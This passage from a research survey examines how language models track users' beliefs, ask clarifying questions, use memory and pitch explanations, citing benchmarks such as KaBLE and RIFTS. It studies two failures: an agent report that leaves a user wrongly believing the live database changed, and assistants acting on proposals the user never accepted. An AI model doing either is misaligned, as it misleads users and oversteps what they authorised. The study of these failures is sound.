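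A test for false beliefs could apply Zhang's twin design to the migration report. The script would run on a test copy in one version and on the live database in the other, with everything else the same. People who have seen only the user's request and the agent's report would then say which database changed, with "can't tell" as an option, and how sure they are. If the report leaves out which database changed, readers should answer "live" about equally often in both versions, and those who do so in the test-copy version will be wrong. The "can't tell" option would separate readers who have a false belief from those who only lack a fact.

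The test would also need a version in which the user already knows about the test copy. An agent that takes account of its reader should mention the copy more often to someone who hasn't heard of it. The experimenters would also ask the agent, in a separate call, whether the user knows about the copy. They could then count how often it correctly answers "no" but still leaves readers confident of the wrong database.

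## KaBLE: users who state a false belief

In most of the tests so far, a model has to work out a character's beliefs from what the character saw or heard. Users sometimes state their beliefs, so the model doesn't have to infer them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this case, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), which tests whether models distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact.

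The benchmark starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half are facts that the researchers checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the other half are versions of those facts with a key detail changed. The researchers put every sentence into 13 kinds of question, which makes 13,000 questions. Some ask whether the sentence is true, and others ask whether a particular person believes it. Still others use "know" instead of "believe", because people can believe something false but cannot know it. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that when someone claimed to know a falsehood, the models rarely pointed out the contradiction.

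### The user's belief and the fact

The most relevant questions here have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The correct answer is "Yes" whether or not X is true, because the user has just said that they believe it.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) gives an example of this mistake. A user says they suppose that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, then asks whether they suppose this. Gemma 3 12B reasoned that Muslims ruled the Holy Land at the time and that the pope was Urban II, so it answered "No". Its history is correct, but the answer should have been "Yes", because the user asked what they supposed and not whether it was true.

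The problem also occurs outside multiple-choice questions. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, the senior author of the KaBLE study, describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. He says ChatGPT responds with a request for more context and an explanation that the idea is a myth, rather than answering "10%".

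### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and reports results for 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), calls GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models "newer" and the rest "older". The table shows how much less often the models acknowledged false beliefs than true ones.

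| Models | The user's belief ("I believe that…") | Someone else's belief ("Mary believes that…") |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 38.6% less often | 15.5% less often |
| Newer | 34.3% less often | 1.6% less often |

The newer models had almost stopped failing to acknowledge false beliefs held by other people, such as Mary, but they had barely improved at acknowledging the user's. According to Dolan, they acknowledged 95% of other people's false beliefs and only 62.6% of the user's. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of the user's true beliefs and 64.4% of the false ones. For the reasoning model R1, the rate fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones.

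A lack of factual knowledge doesn't explain these errors. When asked directly whether a sentence was true, the newer models were correct about 91% of the time for both true and false sentences. If anything, their knowledge contributed to the errors, which were concentrated where the user's belief conflicted with what the models knew.

### Inability or habit

A model might deny the user's belief because it fails to represent the user as someone whose beliefs can differ from the facts. Alternatively, it might represent the belief correctly but have learned to correct any falsehood. Dolan reports that the researchers favour the second explanation and attribute the behaviour to training that prioritises factual accuracy and helpfulness.

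The scores for Mary are the best evidence against a general inability to separate belief from fact. The questions about Mary and the user have the same structure, false claim and answer, so a model with that inability would fail both. But the scores don't show much understanding of Mary, because a model can answer "Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X?" by matching the words. They also don't rule out a narrower inability, where a model can attribute false beliefs to people it reads about but not to the person it is talking to.

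The question may partly explain these errors. People often ask what Mary believes, but hardly anyone asks someone else to confirm a belief they have just stated. A cooperative listener, in Grice's sense, would look for a more sensible purpose and might conclude that the user wants to know whether the belief is right. Dolan reports that the score of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question became "Do I really believe that X?" The same inference could explain this result. Dolan takes the drop as a sign of superficial pattern matching, but "really" also invites doubt about the belief.

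### Telling models not to check the facts

Nguyen and Salim tested the habit explanation directly by adding one of three instructions to the question. The first told the model that its job was to answer about the user's stated belief and not to check facts, the second required it to check the facts first, and the third left the choice to the model. They tested ten open models with the verbs "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Without any instruction, the models acknowledged an average of 48.3% of false beliefs. This fell to 37.2% when they were required to check facts and rose to 80.7% when they were told not to.

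All three instructions mentioned "the user's stated belief", but that reminder alone does not seem to explain most of the improvement, because the optional version also included it and raised the score only to 56.8%.

The next table shows the results for "believe" alone in seven of the ten models.

| Model | True beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs, fact-checking forbidden |
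|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

For most of these models, habit is a better explanation than inability. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B went from acknowledging a third of the false beliefs to nearly all of them after one added sentence, which can't have taught it a new ability. But the tiny Llama 3.2 3B missed most of the true beliefs too, so it seems to have had trouble with the question itself.

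Nguyen and Salim tested four Qwen 3.5 models from 2026, and three did much worse than the older Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so the problem has not simply faded as models improved. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading proprietary models. The proprietary models in the 2025 study are several generations old. They included o3-mini and Claude 3.7, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*.

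### Judging whether the user is right

The models' written reasoning also points to fact-checking. In 42.9% of a sample of 9,000 answers, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these answers were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This correlation doesn't show that fact-checking caused the errors, since something about a question could both prompt a fact-check and make the question harder.

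When a user wrote "I seriously doubt that X" and asked whether they seriously doubted it, the models acknowledged 69.1% of doubts about false claims and only 54.4% of doubts about true ones. They seem to have been judging whether the user was right, since it is right to doubt a false claim and wrong to doubt a true one. If they had been answering "Is X true?" instead, they would have said "No" more often when X was false, as with "I believe". Judging the user's opinion takes some grasp of what that opinion is.

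The gap between true and false claims was widest, at 50 percentage points, for "I vaguely remember that X". Some of those errors are defensible because "remember" normally implies that the thing happened, so a careful reader could say that nobody remembers Buddhist rule in Jerusalem. That defense doesn't apply to "I am certain", since people can be certain of false things, yet its gap was 49 points, compared with 28 for "believe".

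All these results share a weakness. The right answer is always "Yes", so anything that makes a model more agreeable will raise its score. Nguyen and Salim reordered the options to check that models weren't picking the first one, but models could still favor "Yes" in any position. False-belief stories needed true-belief controls for much the same reason. Here the control would be a question such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that Y?", where the model should not say "Yes".

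A separate experiment answers this objection for one model. Nguyen and Salim changed Llama 3.1 8B internally to weaken the influence of the claim's words on its answer. The model then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%. When asked whether the false claims were true, it still rejected 80% of them, down from 83%, whereas a model that had only become more agreeable should have started accepting them. The same change did little or nothing for the other nine models.

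### Evidence from inside the models

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied how models internally separate a belief from a fact. The researchers gave three open models of about 7 billion parameters prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red". One part of a model's internal state held the colour, and a different part determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or with reality. The researchers could switch the model between the two answers by copying the second part from one prompt to another, without changing which colour was the believed one and which was the real one.

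A model built this way could represent someone's belief correctly and still answer with the fact instead, as the habit explanation requires. But the experiment tested beliefs held by characters, and the prompt stated both colours. It is still unknown whether models handle a user's belief the same way when the conflicting fact comes from their training.

Other findings suggest that models represent little about the people they talk to. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, found that 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, recognised that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is odd mostly by recalling a known rule about such sentences, not by reasoning about the speaker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had users introduce themselves as anything from beginners to professors before giving an opinion. The users' stated expertise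 hardly affected the answers of seven small open models, and the two models whose internal states they examined represented the different kinds of user in much the same way.

Wang and colleagues' main result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models habitually correct users. They gave the seven models multiple-choice exam questions, each with a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was wrong. The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, and even the most resistant model did so 46.6% of the time. They chose the suggested answer less often when the remark attributed it to someone else ("They believe…"). One of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B, denied or failed to confirm about half of the user's false beliefs in KaBLE's questions.

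A model with a firm habit of correcting users would have corrected these too. Across the two experiments, the model often answers with the fact when asked about the user's belief, and with the belief when asked about the fact. Both errors are more common with the user's beliefs than with a third person's, so good scores on stories about other people may be weak evidence of how well a model keeps track of what its own user believes.

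### When the fact quietly replaces the belief

Most of the errors models make on KaBLE would not mislead anyone. Someone who learns that Urban II called the First Crusade loses a false belief, and they already knew what they had believed. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, recommends that a system first register what the user believes and then correct it if necessary. The order matters because the belief determines which correction the user needs. Zou similarly told Dolan that an AI tutor has to recognise what a student is confused about before it can help.

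The risk is greater when a model reasons from the fact without mentioning it. Suppose a user writes, "I think my train leaves at six. How early should I get to the station?" The assistant has the booking in its context, and the train leaves at five. It answers, "Twenty minutes before departure is plenty." That is true, but the user will arrive at twenty to six, forty minutes after the train has left. If the assistant has simply replaced the user's six o'clock with five, "before departure" has only one possible meaning and the answer seems complete. It would have to keep track of both times to recognize that the user will misread the answer and needs to be told the departure time.

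A habit of correcting falsehoods would help here, because an assistant that checked the user's first sentence would say that the train leaves at five. But the habit only helps when the user states the false belief. The user in the migration example never wrote "I believe the script will run on the live database", so the agent had no false sentence to correct.

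## Conversations in which the model presumes shared knowledge

Users rarely state their false beliefs, so a good conversation partner has to look for them. People do this with what linguists call grounding acts, which build and check common ground. They ask what the other person meant (clarification), signal understanding with phrases such as "I see" (acknowledgment), and check that the other person has understood, for example by asking "Is that the database you had in mind?"

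*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić et al., 2023) gives an example from an English lesson. A student says that she leads her class, which is "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?", and the student can confirm or correct this. Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 congratulated her and wrote that "being the leader of your class is a big responsibility". It responded as if both sides already meant the same thing by "leader", so nothing in the exchange would reveal a difference in meaning.

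### GPT-3.5 and people in the same conversations

Shaikh's team took 100 conversations from each of three collections, one of emotional support, one of English teaching and one of requests for charity donations. At each of the supporter's, teacher's or fundraiser's turns, GPT-3.5 read the conversation so far and wrote its own next message. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels for grounding acts against their own, then used GPT-4 to label the human and model messages. The acts counted were clarifications, acknowledgments and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the asker has already understood. Each cell gives the share of messages containing the act, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

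| Conversations | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Charity appeals | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

The researchers found that the model was, on average, 77.5% less likely than people to produce a grounding act. It also produced them in different places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the model's placement of follow-ups and acknowledgments scored about 11 against people's, and its placement of clarifications scored close to 0. Two people reading the same emotional-support conversations scored only about 37 against each other, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

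The researchers then looked for the cause in the models' training. Developers usually train a model first on example answers and then on preferences, using pairs of answers marked to show which one people or another model preferred. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, the first stage did not change how well the model's grounding acts matched people's, but the match got worse as preference training went on. Preference training may also make grounding acts rarer, but this is less certain. They became 7% to 12% less frequent in a set of Llama models, while Mistral gave more acknowledgments after preference training.

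One possible reason lies in the preference data, where only 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Someone comparing two single replies will tend to choose the one that answers the request, even if a question would have led to a better answer two turns later. A model trained on such comparisons could therefore fail to ask questions without having misjudged the user.

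When GPT-3.5 was told to ask more questions, its follow-ups in the emotional-support conversations rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, well above the 27.9% for humans. It added few clarifications, and those it added were in the wrong places.

### Breakdowns in real user logs

The models in that study are long out of date, and they were writing single replies in other people's conversations. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real people talking with OpenAI's models, taken from Bing Chat and the public WildChat collection. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

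These ratios compare assistants with their users, who have more reason to ask. In a third collection, people played the assistant, and they too asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. But the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected the assistant or reworded a request in about 23% of turns with the models and about 7% with people. The tasks also differed between the collections, so the kind of assistant may not fully explain these differences.

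Misunderstandings tended to continue once they had started. In WildChat, 12% of conversations opened with the user already trying to fix a misunderstanding. After such a turn, the next was also a repair 30% of the time. An early misunderstanding could cause later ones, but a difficult request could also cause both.

The researchers used the logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. They trained a small model to predict how users would continue, and selected requests where it confidently and correctly predicted that the user would have to repair, clarify or follow up. One such request reads, in full, "I need to remove a heart". About a quarter of the requests need no question, such as a request to convert a piece of code.

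Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no clarifying question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. A model that never asked anything would score about 25%, so an average this low means they nearly always answered straight away. Not all of those answers were bad, since "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a request that needs clarification, but a short list of common causes would serve many people well. An added instruction to ask whenever the prediction called for it raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 54%.

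It can be hard to say who in a conversation presumed too much. *Conversational common ground* (Liberman, 2026) gives an everyday example from July 2026. The linguist Liberman opened the Claude app and saw a note that Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, was unavailable. He asked when that would change, and Claude answered about a video game called Fable. Claude failed as a listener rather than as a speaker, and Liberman formed no false belief. He saw the mistake at once and rephrased the question. A commenter suspected that the note appeared only in the app's interface and that Claude had never received it. If so, Liberman had wrongly assumed that Claude could see the note.

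### Noticing other people's misunderstandings

A model that rarely asks might still notice when a conversation has gone wrong. Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, tested this on 200 chats in which one person helped another with the Ubuntu operating system. Three computer science students marked where the two people made different assumptions about what knowledge they shared. In one chat, the helper asks what error the "cd" command gives, assuming the other person knows how to run it, but the other person asks what to type.

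GPT-4o found 71% of these misunderstandings, but 60% of the places it marked were false alarms. It did better when someone openly asked for an explanation. When GPT-4o was given notes on the technical terms, 77% of the misunderstandings it caught included such a request, compared with 65% of those it missed. It also tended to miss misunderstandings that came later in a chat.

GPT-4o missed a misunderstanding in one chat where a helper suggested checking a connection with a program called nmap. The other person asked, "how about nmap?", meaning how to use it. The helper took this as a suggestion and replied, "yeah, i said nmap". To spot the misunderstanding, a reader has to notice that the reply doesn't fit what the question meant. In another chat, a helper told someone to "try" a command, and the person typed the word "try" as part of it. GPT-4o marked the right passage there but gave the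 wrong reason.

The human helper in the nmap chat was confused too, and the three students often disagreed about where the problem was. The study also covers only misunderstandings that surfaced. A user who confidently accepts a misleading report writes nothing that a reader of the log could mark, so these misunderstandings are probably even harder to identify.

### When memory turns a proposal into an agreement

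Many assistants now keep notes about a user between conversations. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish notes that record facts about the user from notes that record arrangements the user and the assistant have agreed on. A user's dislike of sales pitches, for example, does not authorise the assistant to turn them down.

In one of their 160 scenarios, a user mentions an invitation from Marta, a friend from painting class. The assistant offers to accept all future invitations when the user is free. In one version, the user tells it to make that the default. In the other, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, Kevin from work invites the user for birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept in the first case and ask the user in the second, and it gets credit only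 if it does both.

Chen's team tested four models, mostly small, cheap versions, with four memory systems. The models handled between 0% and 23% of the pairs correctly. A model that always asked or always acted would score 0%, so the low scores don't mean that every individual decision was wrong.

Memory software creates part of the problem when it compresses a conversation into short statements about the user. In another scenario, the assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changes the subject to a passport. One memory system stored this as "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks", omitting that the assistant had suggested the idea and that the user had never responded. All four models later bought an audiobook on that basis, and one model's output gave the user's preference as the reason. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, routinely made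 the same mistake. They stored 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Remembering more can make this worse. With one memory system, the model Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. Adding the text of the assistant's proposals to the memory raised the figure to 53%. It fell to 29% when the memory also recorded whether the user had accepted.

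Faulty notes only partly explain the errors, because the models did no better with the complete conversations, handling 3% to 14% of pairs correctly. In 71% of those errors, an independent check could determine from the text whether the user had agreed. This resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind, though Chen's team did not ask the models directly what the user had accepted.

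The proposed remedy is a ledger that records who suggested each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. A program checks the ledger before the assistant does anything consequential. With complete conversations, this method raised DeepSeek-Flash's share of correct pairs from 6% to 56%.

Real users are less clear than the ones in the benchmark. Of 395 proposals by assistants in WildChat, users explicitly accepted 7% and ignored 24%. For another 41%, they carried on with the proposed activity without saying they accepted it. They may have been agreeing only for the time being, but an assistant that insisted on explicit consent would have to ask about most of its proposals.

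In these cases, the assistant has the first false belief, in the sense that it treats an arrangement as agreed when it isn't. This can easily give the user a false belief too. A user who never answered the offer about invitations has good reason to think that Kevin is still waiting for a reply, and a vague "All set" from the assistant would not correct that.

### Listing what is unknown about the user

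Facts in memory can also make a model less likely to mention what information it still lacks. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) asked five models for advice on behalf of ten invented people. The models mentioned fewer relevant gaps in their information when given a short summary of the person than when given nothing. Llama 3.3 70B's average fell from 1.76 gaps per answer to 1.09. The share of answers with invented details rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%.

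Litvak and Liu propose giving the model a list of six things it may not know about a person: their health, their deadlines and stage of life, what is at stake for them, their history, their other roles, and their feelings. Each item is either filled in or marked "unknown". With both this list and the summary, Llama mentioned 2.89 gaps, and invented details fell to between 1.7% and 4.0% across the five models.

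The fall in invented details is more telling than the mentions of unknowns, because a list of unknowns naturally prompts a model to mention them. Another language model did the grading, and the people were fictional. The six headings cover the user's life, not what the user has seen or been told. For a coding agent, a more useful heading might be "what the user knows about how I did this", which would be blank when the agent started writing its report.

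### What a question costs

Constant checking is tiresome, and people don't do it. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people play someone answering a question, such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. Participants tended to list all the options when there were few. They asked what the customer wanted more often when there were many options and they had no idea which one the customer had in mind. In a second experiment, people were somewhat more inclined to ask which door to break down with a sledgehammer than which kitchen cabinet to open.

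Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this by expected regret, which is how much someone stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information:

expected regret = Σ P(g) · [best U(g, r) − U(g, r*)]

Here g is something the other person might want, P(g) is its probability, U(g, r) is how well response r would serve it, and r* is the response that currently looks best. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which database the user means, and a wrong guess would waste two hours of the user's time. The expected regret is 10% of 120 minutes, or 12 minutes, so a question that takes one minute is worth asking. If the user would spot a wrong guess immediately and fix it in two minutes, the expected regret is only 12 seconds, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

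*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this kind of estimate before each question. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, whether or not a question would have helped.

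Questions also burden some users more than others. *LHAW* (2026) told agents in some runs that the user was a busy executive whom they should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The agents gained more from each question when working for the executive than for a supervisor, but they completed more of the work for the supervisor. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to stay within the effort that users choose to give.

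The argument for guessing assumes that the user will notice a wrong guess. In the migration story, the user reads that the script finished without errors and sees nothing to correct, so a mistake that would take a minute to fix lasts until the release fails. Instead of asking a question or guessing silently, the agent can go ahead and state its assumption, such as "I ran it on the test copy", which takes the user about two seconds to read.

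## Explanations at the wrong depth and answers without their caveats

People who ask a model about medicine or science usually know much less about the subject than the model does, so the answer has to fit what they already know. An answer may be at the wrong depth because it relies on ideas the reader has never met or skips facts the reader needs. For example, many users would not understand "I ran it against the staging replica." "I ran it on the test copy" states the same fact in simpler words, but it helps only users who know what a test copy is. An answer may also leave out a caveat, a limit on whom or what a claim applies to.

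### Advice for experts, novices and teenagers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) tested how six models adapt their advice on quitting smoking to the person asking. They wrote twelve one-line self-descriptions, one for each combination of four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) and three levels of claimed expertise. The three 40-year-olds were an office manager with no medical background, someone who had read up on quitting, and a lung specialist who smoked in secret. The researchers paired each description with four questions: how to quit, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant.

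The researchers asked every model every question five times, with and without an added prompt. A program then searched the 2,880 answers for seven kinds of fact: nicotine replacement, prescription medicines, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quitlines and stopping abruptly. The last two columns below leave out the pregnancy question, for which the medical guidance is different.

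| Model | Facts given to experts, compared with novices (no added prompt) | Average facts, no added prompt | Average facts, with added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.43 fewer | 3.71 | 5.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 fewer | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 fewer | 5.01 | 5.14 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.52 fewer | 6.14 | 5.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.34 fewer | 4.41 | 5.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.20 more | 4.86 | 6.05 |

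Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than they gave novices. One of Claude Sonnet's answers to the lung specialist discussed the shame that health workers who smoke often feel, but gave only two of the seven kinds of fact. The omissions may have been reasonable given what a lung specialist is likely to know, but Yousefi and colleagues point out that a doctor can know that a drug exists without ever having considered taking it.

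The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so the study can't show that the claim of expertise caused the difference. No one checked the program's counts by hand, and the program would miss an answer that called varenicline, one of the prescription drugs, a "partial agonist", as a doctor might. The researchers doubt that experts got the same facts in denser language, because the Claude models' answers to experts were no longer than those to novices, but answers of the same length can differ in how technical they are.

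The added prompt instructed the models to give everyone the same minimum set of core facts whenever they were relevant, while adapting the tone and vocabulary. It narrowed the gap between experts and novices in three of the five models that had one. It also raised the average number of facts in every model but Grok, though this is less impressive because the prompt specified five of the seven kinds of fact that the program counted. Grok's answers shrank from 622 words to 296 and mentioned health risks less often, despite the instruction to include them.

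Without the prompt, all six models mentioned prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to any older group. GPT-5.5 mentioned them in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to the two oldest groups. Some of that difference is medically justified, since US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. But a teenager who reads a list of ways to quit with no medicines on it may conclude that none exist.

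With the prompt, the models named these medicines in 75% to 100% of their answers to teenagers, which creates the opposite risk. One of Claude Sonnet's answers to the 16-year-old novice included the claim that varenicline and bupropion "roughly double quit rates". Unless the answer also includes a caveat that the drugs are not approved for people that young, the teenager could think they are an ordinary option. A minimum set of facts without the right caveats can therefore mislead some readers.

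### Explanations that miss their level

Too much depth can also leave a reader with a false belief. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that is too technical for someone with high-school physics. It answers "Why is the sky blue?" by stating that, at a solar zenith angle of 90°, Rayleigh scattering (the scattering of sunlight by air molecules) causes only a third of the blue overhead. At that angle, the sun is on the horizon. A reader who skips the unfamiliar term will think that the usual explanation, scattering, is mostly wrong even at noon.

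Joshi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could tailor explanations to a reader's level of education. They had it answer 400 "why" questions three times each, for readers with a primary-school, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level identified it correctly only about half the time, when guessing would give a third. They judged most of the explanations to be at high-school level. Raters correctly placed 79% of the web texts that the researchers collected for 40 of the questions, but these texts had an advantage because they came from sources that already catered to each level, such as research papers and a forum for simple explanations.

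In a second experiment, people with different educational backgrounds said whether an explanation had taught them something new that connected with what they already knew. GPT-4's explanations did this about 20% less often than the web texts, even though the researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that raters had placed at the intended level. People with physics degrees fared worst, finding GPT-4's graduate-level explanation informative for only 19% of questions. GPT-4 is now very old, and the study compared newer models only on automatic measures such as readability. Those models were all small, and their explanations for different levels also overlapped heavily.

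Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, looked for similar mismatches in 25,033 real conversations with Bing Copilot. GPT-4 Turbo rated each user's expertise from the user's own messages, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It then used only Copilot's messages to rate the expertise of the user Copilot seemed to be addressing. Copilot wrote above the user's level in 57.4% of conversations and below it in 4.23%. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because an expert who types a short question can look like a novice.

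Users seemed less satisfied when Copilot wrote below their level, and they seemed to like expert-level answers whatever their own level, even though novices wrote more when the answers were simpler. These are only correlations, and a language model estimated the satisfaction scores too. If the pattern is real, training models to satisfy users could lead them to give answers that are too advanced, since a reader may be satisfied with an impressive answer they have misunderstood.

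### Judging what people find hard

To explain something at the right depth, a model has to predict which parts the reader will struggle with. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 4,000 exam questions in medicine, English and mathematics, whose difficulty was known from real students' results. They showed more than 20 models each question with its correct answer and asked them to estimate how hard the question was. They then compared the models' rankings with the students' results, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

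The average correlation was only 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, and the more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models also tended to underestimate how hard the questions were for students. Their scores barely changed when the researchers told them to answer as weak students. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the medical questions right as itself and 93.9% as a weak student.

A person can often guess what others will find hard from what they found hard themselves. To see whether this could work for models, Li and colleagues treated the models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty from their mistakes:

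P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is how hard the question is for models. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The correlation between β and the difficulty for students was 0.39 in mathematics and 0.13 in medicine. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models, so a model's own mistakes are a poor guide to where students will struggle.

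Knowing too much can't fully explain this result, which Li and colleagues call the curse of knowledge. Llama 2 7B, one of the least knowledgeable models, ranked the questions almost at random, with a correlation of 0.04. A model seems to need both enough knowledge to understand a question and a way to discount that knowledge when judging how hard the question is for someone else. The study has no figures for teachers, who might also find this judgment difficult.

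### From one study to everyone

A reader who lacks background knowledge also depends on the answer to say how far a claim extends. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader:

- A statement about particular patients becomes a generic, meaning a claim about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most".
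- The past tense becomes the present, so "reduced" turns into "reduces".
- A description of what happened becomes a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the same abstracts contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
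| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models generalise more. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may have made models more likely to produce confident, widely applicable statements because the people who rate answers like such statements. In a separate test on 100 medical articles, the odds of containing a general conclusion were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries that specialists had written for other doctors.

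These counts measure wording rather than truth. One summary changed the finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat to the claim that it "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. Few readers would believe something different as a result. A more important change involved a trial which found that a weekly injection of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, without mentioning the dose or how short the trial was.

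Readers differ in how broadly they interpret generic research conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people rated how widely such conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Biomedical researchers rated them about half a point lower than lay people did, and psychologists about a third of a point lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point higher than lay people did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 half a point higher.

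The differences are modest, but they suggest that a sentence a researcher finds cautious enough can sound sweeping to everyone else. The models' own ratings complicate the explanation that a model drops a limit because it assumes the reader knows it. The model may instead treat the broad version as a fair summary. Peters and colleagues warn that such ratings show patterns in a model's responses, not its beliefs.

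### Where "the drug reduces relapse" stops being accurate

Suppose a trial recruits adults who have recovered from depression while taking a drug. Half stay on the drug for a year and half switch to a placebo. Of those who stay on it, 20% relapse, compared with 40% of those who switch. If the drug never causes a relapse, then of every 100 people who stay on it, 60 would have stayed well anyway, 20 stay well because of it, and 20 relapse despite it.

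A model summarises a trial's result as "the drug reduces relapse". A psychiatrist understands this as a claim about the average effect in patients like those in the trial, but a lay reader may think the drug works for everyone who takes it. Small changes to the wording can make the sentence inaccurate.

| Sentence | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|
| "Among adults who had recovered on the drug, fewer relapsed within a year if they stayed on it." | Yes |
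| "The drug reduces relapse." | Yes, as a claim about the average for such patients |
| "The drug reduces relapse in everyone with depression." | No. The trial included no teenagers and nobody whom the drug had failed to help. |
| "If you stay on the drug, you won't relapse." | No. One in five did. |
| "Patients should stay on the drug." | The trial can't settle this alone, because it also depends on side effects and on what the patient wants. |

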